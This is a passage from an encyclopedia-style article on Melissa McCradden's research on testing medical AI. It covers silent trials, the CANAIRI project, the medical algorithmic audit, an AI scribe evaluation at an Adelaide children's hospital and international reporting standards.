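None of the six elements requires anyone to explain how the model reached its answer. McCradden and colleagues considered explanations desirable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for responsible use. Doctors already prescribe treatments that work in good trials even when nobody fully understands why they work, and the framework applies the same standard to AI. In 2024 McCradden and the legal scholar Ian Stedman addressed the legal side in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, which is about how doctors can justify decisions made with the help of an unexplainable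 model. A doctor can still point out that the tool did well in a trial, that this patient resembles the people in it, and that the other findings support the same conclusion.

There is a strong case for requiring explanations as well as trials. A trial measures how a tool performs on average, but a particular patient may be unusual, and an explanation could reveal that the model has missed something important. It could also expose a shortcut, such as the chest tube, before anyone is hurt. The comparison with drugs is also limited, because a drug does not stop working when a hospital changes its file format, as the kidney model did. And if a doctor follows a model that nobody understands, an injured patient may be unable to find out what went wrong or who was responsible. Courts are used to examining a person's reasons, but the most important reasons for the doctor's decision may be missing.

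This case is most convincing for models simple enough that people can follow every step. If such a model is as accurate as an opaque one, a hospital has good reason to choose it. The case is weaker for explanations that a second program adds afterwards, because these can be wrong or misleading. Some clinicians in McCradden's interview study trusted an explanation that contradicted another one. The kidney model produced heat maps of the areas that most influenced its prediction, but the researchers found the file problem by comparing the images and rerunning the model.

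McCradden and her colleagues want hospitals to rely on evidence instead, but this is also hard to get. They had not yet tested whether their framework improves the use of AI. Even for IDx-DR, which they chose partly because it had been studied so much, they found no study of whether patients saw a specialist sooner or had fewer sight problems.

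## Posts and projects in Adelaide since 2024

In 2024 McCradden became AI director of WCHN, a clinical research fellow at AIML and one of AIML's deputy directors. Her University of Adelaide profile lists all three posts as ongoing. The Hospital Research Foundation Group, a South Australian charity, funds her fellowship in the ethics of AI for children's care. In 2025 she also became WCHN's deputy research director. As in Toronto, she works for a children's hospital and alongside the computer scientists who develop new models.

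In December 2024, the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) announced McCradden and Minh Hoai Nguyen, a professor of computer vision, as deputy directors. Nguyen was to look after relations with the university's computing and mathematics school, while McCradden would concentrate on health and clinical work, according to AIML's *AIML academics appointed Deputy Directors*. She hoped to "expand and amplify the safety and ethics work" there and to do more research with diverse Australian communities. She has since started an Australian version of the SickKids study of young people's views and a project to help the public understand health AI. She was promoted to associate professor in November 2025, according to AIML's *AIML celebrates academic promotions and ARC Discovery Project successes* (2025).

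She kept two roles at SickKids, as an adjunct scientist in its research institute and a member of its research ethics board.

Her university, the University of Adelaide, merged with the University of South Australia to form Adelaide University. AIML has been part of the combined institution since 2026.

AIML's director, Simon Lucey, left in September 2026, according to Adelaide University's *AIML Director steps down, moves into new venture* (2026). McCradden's post seems unaffected, since her profile still listed it as ongoing in late October. The leadership list in the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Our people* does not show whether she kept the post, because the list named no deputy directors even in July, before Lucey left.

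### CANAIRI

In Adelaide, McCradden leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international project to write guidance for silent trials. The name plays on the canaries that miners once used to detect poisonous gas.

She dates the project to 2019, when she was working with the AI team at SickKids. The team had trained and tested tools for years, and she saw how much depended on the silent trial. On the project's University of Adelaide page, she called this stage the "algorithm graveyard" because so many models failed there. She thinks hospitals should welcome these failures, because finding them early lets hospitals focus on the models that work and makes people less likely to lose faith in AI after repeated disappointments. She was surprised to learn that most places did not test this way, according to the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's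 *Project CANAIRI takes flight*.

CANAIRI's steering group had 30 members at that point, including the AIML researchers Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Lyle Palmer and the psychologist Carolyn Semmler, who studies how people make decisions. The project also works with young people, caregivers and the Aboriginal Health Unit at the Women's and Children's Hospital. Many of McCradden's Toronto collaborators joined too. Goldenberg, Joshi, Anderson and Mazwi all co-wrote the 28-author paper that introduced the project, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*. The Centre for Augmented Reasoning, part of AIML, provided funding.

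The group prefers the term "translational trial" because it wants hospitals to test more than accuracy. A model can be right about every patient and still fail if its alerts arrive after the ward round, if nobody has time to read them or if the hospital cannot afford to maintain it. CANAIRI therefore wants tests to also cover human factors, fit with hospital systems, law, ethics, cost, environmental effects and public acceptance. It argues that test conditions should be as close as possible to those at the bedside.

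This is a sensible list, but the new name could make the studies even harder to find, because researchers already use "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" for much the same thing. Newcomers also can't tell from "translational" that the outputs stay hidden, since the word is common in medicine for any work that brings a discovery into care.

CANAIRI's members planned first to review published silent trials and interview people who had run them. They would then survey experts to agree on practical guidance, and finally produce resources for patients, clinicians, developers and managers. The review came out in early 2026. The guidance was still in development that February, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

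### What silent trials have measured

Lana Tikhomirov, a PhD student whom McCradden co-supervises, led *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* with Semmler, McCradden and others, and *Nature Health* published it. According to the preprint, the team searched the research databases PubMed, Web of Science and Scopus for studies from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, of which 75 met their criteria.

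The 75 studies differed widely in what they called the test, why they did it and what they reported. Nearly all gave technical measures, such as the AUROC or the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer described checking the model's outputs against patients' actual conditions, and those checks varied in thoroughness. Researchers also reported less about how staff would work with the tool and whether they had consulted the people it would affect.

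The missing checks are the more serious problem, because every accuracy figure depends on them. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia and the researchers score it against the diagnosis codes in the hospital's records. If doctors often enter the wrong code, the researchers can mark correct predictions as wrong, or accept ones that repeat the doctors' mistakes. To check the codes, someone has to look at the scans and notes of at least some patients.

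The review is good evidence of what researchers publish, but it cannot show what all hospitals do. A hospital that tests a product quietly before buying it has little reason to write a paper, and the search probably missed some studies because of the confusion over names. CANAIRI's interviews may help, since people can describe tests they never published.

### Whether silent trials should be mandatory

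When the review came out, McCradden said she would like silent trials to become "a mandatory part of the process of adopting AI tools in medicine". She argued that many models fail in real use and that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. She did not say in the announcement who would enforce the requirement or whether it would cover every kind of tool.

Regulatory approval is not a substitute for a silent trial. Researchers have tested the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). Only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. A silent trial would not fill this gap, but it would give the hospital some evidence of its own about a product that may come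 with very little.

It would also cost money. *AI as an intervention* recommended silent trials partly as preparation for randomised trials, which are expensive. A silent trial is cheap by comparison, but it would still be an added expense for most hospitals, which would otherwise run neither. Drawing on the kidney study at SickKids, Kwong and colleagues listed what a hospital needs: enough patients, AI expertise, a close partnership between clinicians and researchers, somewhere to store the data and the model, and a senior clinician who can find the funding. A large children's hospital with its own AI programme has all of these, but a small rural hospital may have none.

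Low patient numbers are the hardest of these problems to fix. The first kidney trial covered 523 kidneys in about five months, and a hospital with a tenth as many patients would need around four years to match it. A shorter trial would give a much less precise estimate. If a model catches 16 of 20 ill patients, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, whereas if it catches 160 of 200, the range is 74% to 85%. The uncertainty is even greater for any one group of patients, so a small hospital could learn very little about fairness.

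However, a short trial can still detect a severe failure. A few dozen scans would have shown that something was badly wrong with the kidney model. Such a trial would be a reasonable minimum for a small hospital, even if it could not detect a modest loss of accuracy.

Silent trials can also delay benefits, since patients who come to the hospital during the trial of a tool that works miss out on it. McCradden replies that considering a wider range of problems at the start can "streamline translation and minimise research waste", and that a hospital can try the tool on its own systems before changing how it operates. This is plausible for tools that fail, since the hospital avoids a costly rollout. For tools that pass, the trial mostly adds time, so whether silent trials are worthwhile overall depends on how many tools fail. McCradden's graveyard remark suggests that many did at SickKids, but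 she gave no figure, and a hospital's own experimental models may fail more often than finished products.

CANAIRI intends its guidance to suit different kinds of health service and plans "how-to" resources for them. These could make up for some of the missing expertise, but not for a shortage of patients or money. Small hospitals could also pool their results if each first checks that the tool works with its own equipment.

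Another option is to test products centrally. The Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch proposed in *Off the record* that the country's AI Safety Institute test AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, for bias across accents, languages, gender and culture. The government would then publish a list of approved tools. One national test could include far more kinds of speakers than any single clinic sees, and small hospitals would not have to repeat it. But it would not have caught the file format problem at SickKids. A thorough central test for bias would work well alongside a shorter local test for problems of this kind.

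### The medical algorithmic audit

After a silent trial, someone has to work out which of the mistaken predictions matter. McCradden had helped to develop a method for this while she was at SickKids. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker et al., 2022) describes the method, which adapts an audit that Raji and colleagues had designed for AI in general. She wrote the paper with five others, including Oakden-Rayner and Xiaoxuan Liu, an ophthalmology researcher at the University of Birmingham.

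The method starts from the observation that AI makes different mistakes from people. About 60% to 70% of doctors' errors in reading scans are failures to see something, for instance because it was subtle or they stopped looking after finding another problem. A model examines the whole image every time, but it may rely on the wrong features. A skin cancer model, for example, might respond to the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Liu and colleagues would call this an error even when the diagnosis is correct, because the model is likely to fail on a mole without ink. A doctor and a model with the same accuracy can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

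The audit has five main steps, which the team illustrated with a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays.

The first is scoping, in which the auditors write down what the tool is for and how it should improve care. The hip model was meant to find fractures near the top of the thigh bone, so that patients could get a bed and an operation sooner and avoid unnecessary scans. The auditors also name any outcome that should never happen, comparable to operating on the wrong leg.

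Next, in the mapping stage, the auditors trace the patient's path before and after the model's output and list what could go wrong. They rank the risks using failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique that scores each risk by its severity, its likely frequency and how hard it would be to detect. In the hip audit, the auditors scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4 each. They left out detection because the hospital's existing routine would have missed most of the failures.

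The scores are useful for deciding what to examine first, but they are a poor measure of safety. If auditors multiply them, as engineers usually do, a fatal error that happens at most once in six months scores 4 (4 × 1), the same as a harmless one that happens several times a day (1 × 4). Liu and colleagues warned against setting a cut-off below which a risk counts as acceptable.

The third step, artifact collection, is gathering the documents, data and earlier test results. The auditors find out where the training data came from, because the model is likely to make errors for groups with few patients in the data. Companies rarely let outsiders inspect a model's code. Liu and colleagues thought that auditors could get most of the benefit of inspecting the code by running new cases through the model and examining the outputs, and that developers should make this possible.

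Testing is the fourth and most important step, and it has three parts:

- Auditors look through the individual errors for a pattern, and for surprising ones. The hip model missed at least one fracture that was extremely obvious.
- They compare groups of patients, such as older and younger people, and groups of cases, such as different types of fracture.
- They try to make the model fail by deliberately changing its inputs.

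If auditors compare enough groups, some will look worse by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore treated a poor result in one group as a reason to collect more cases rather than as proof.

In the last step, reflection, the auditors decide what to do about the failures. Developers can retrain the model or change the score at which it raises an alert. A hospital usually cannot alter the product, but it can add human checks, stop using it for certain patients or withdraw it. The auditors then write a summary and plan the next audit.

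This division of work is a strength of the method because it gives hospitals something to do even when a company will not cooperate. The method's heavy reliance on judgement is a weakness. Two teams could score the same risk differently, and neither can test for a failure that nobody has thought of. The authors noted that this kind of risk analysis has had problems with reproducibility and completeness in hospitals.

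### Testing an AI scribe

McCradden's team has adapted the audit for an AI scribe at the Women's and Children's Hospital, in the Child Development Unit, where clinicians assess children and write up their findings. McCradden, Tng and colleagues described the plan in the 2025 preprint *A medical algorithmic audit framework for evaluating the safety, equity, and quality*, and *BMJ Open* published a protocol in 2026.

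In this silent trial, the clinician writes the usual note and the scribe drafts a second note on the same appointment. The researchers compare how long the notes take to review in each workflow and how accurate the final record is. They also describe how the two kinds of note differ, to find where clinicians would need guidance or extra safeguards. The team includes clinicians, consumers, Aboriginal Health representatives and an ethicist.

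A scribe is harder to audit than an X-ray model because there are many good ways to write up an appointment, whereas a hip is either broken or not. The scribe might invent a symptom, leave out a parent's main worry or attribute one person's words to another. The clinician's note is not a perfect standard either, because busy people forget things. Where the two notes disagree, only a recording can show what someone said, but it does not show how a child played or moved.

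According to its title, the protocol includes fairness testing, and other research suggests that speech impairment is one thing to check. In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, researchers tested a scribe on different accents and speech impairments. It recognised speech affected by a cleft palate almost perfectly but was much less accurate with phonological impairment, in which a person mixes up or leaves out speech sounds. A child development clinic probably sees many children with this problem. If the scribe garbles what they say, it will work less well for them than for other children during their assessments.

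McCradden's publication list in October 2026 included the protocol but no results. Other researchers ran a 16-week trial at Gold Coast hospitals, which gives some idea of what to expect. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that clinicians there used the scribe's drafts in real care and accepted 58% of them without changes. Staff and patients mostly liked the scribe, and the researchers found limited evidence of bias but some invented or incorrect content.

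The 58% is hard to interpret, because clinicians may accept a draft without reading it closely. A silent trial avoids this problem by comparing the draft with a note written independently. But it cannot show how carefully clinicians would check drafts on a busy day, or whether the drafts would save them time.

### Standards for trials and data

McCradden has also contributed to several international standards for research on medical AI. Most are reporting guidelines, which list what a paper must include so that readers can judge the study.

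| Standard | What it covers | McCradden's part |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Plans for clinical trials of AI | One of about 40 contributors |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Published results of those trials | One of about 40 contributors |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early studies of AI tools in clinical use | One of many co-authors |
| STANDING Together (2025) | Bias and transparency in health datasets | Fourth-named author |

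*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI, and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI. The two guidelines have much the same contributors, and both require researchers to address the analysis of a model's errors. McCradden, Liu and Oakden-Rayner later helped to design the audit for this problem.

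Her role is clearer in two other papers. In 2022 she was the second author of a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* arguing that reporting guidelines for healthcare AI should cover ethics methods. In 2023 she was a named author of a review of existing standards for health datasets, part of the work behind STANDING Together. That project addresses the problem of datasets that do not record which groups patients belong to. Researchers cannot use such datasets to check how a model performs for each group, and a trial report cannot fix this afterwards.

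Reporting guidelines have a limited effect by themselves. A team can follow every item and still run a poor trial, although readers will notice its flaws more easily. The guidelines also apply only to studies that somebody writes up, so they do not cover hospitals that test a product privately or not at all.

More recently, McCradden co-authored CHART, a 2025 guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, and COMPASS-GH, a 2026 plan for standards on AI that answers general health questions. People can ask a chatbot such questions at home, where a hospital cannot first test it in a silent trial.
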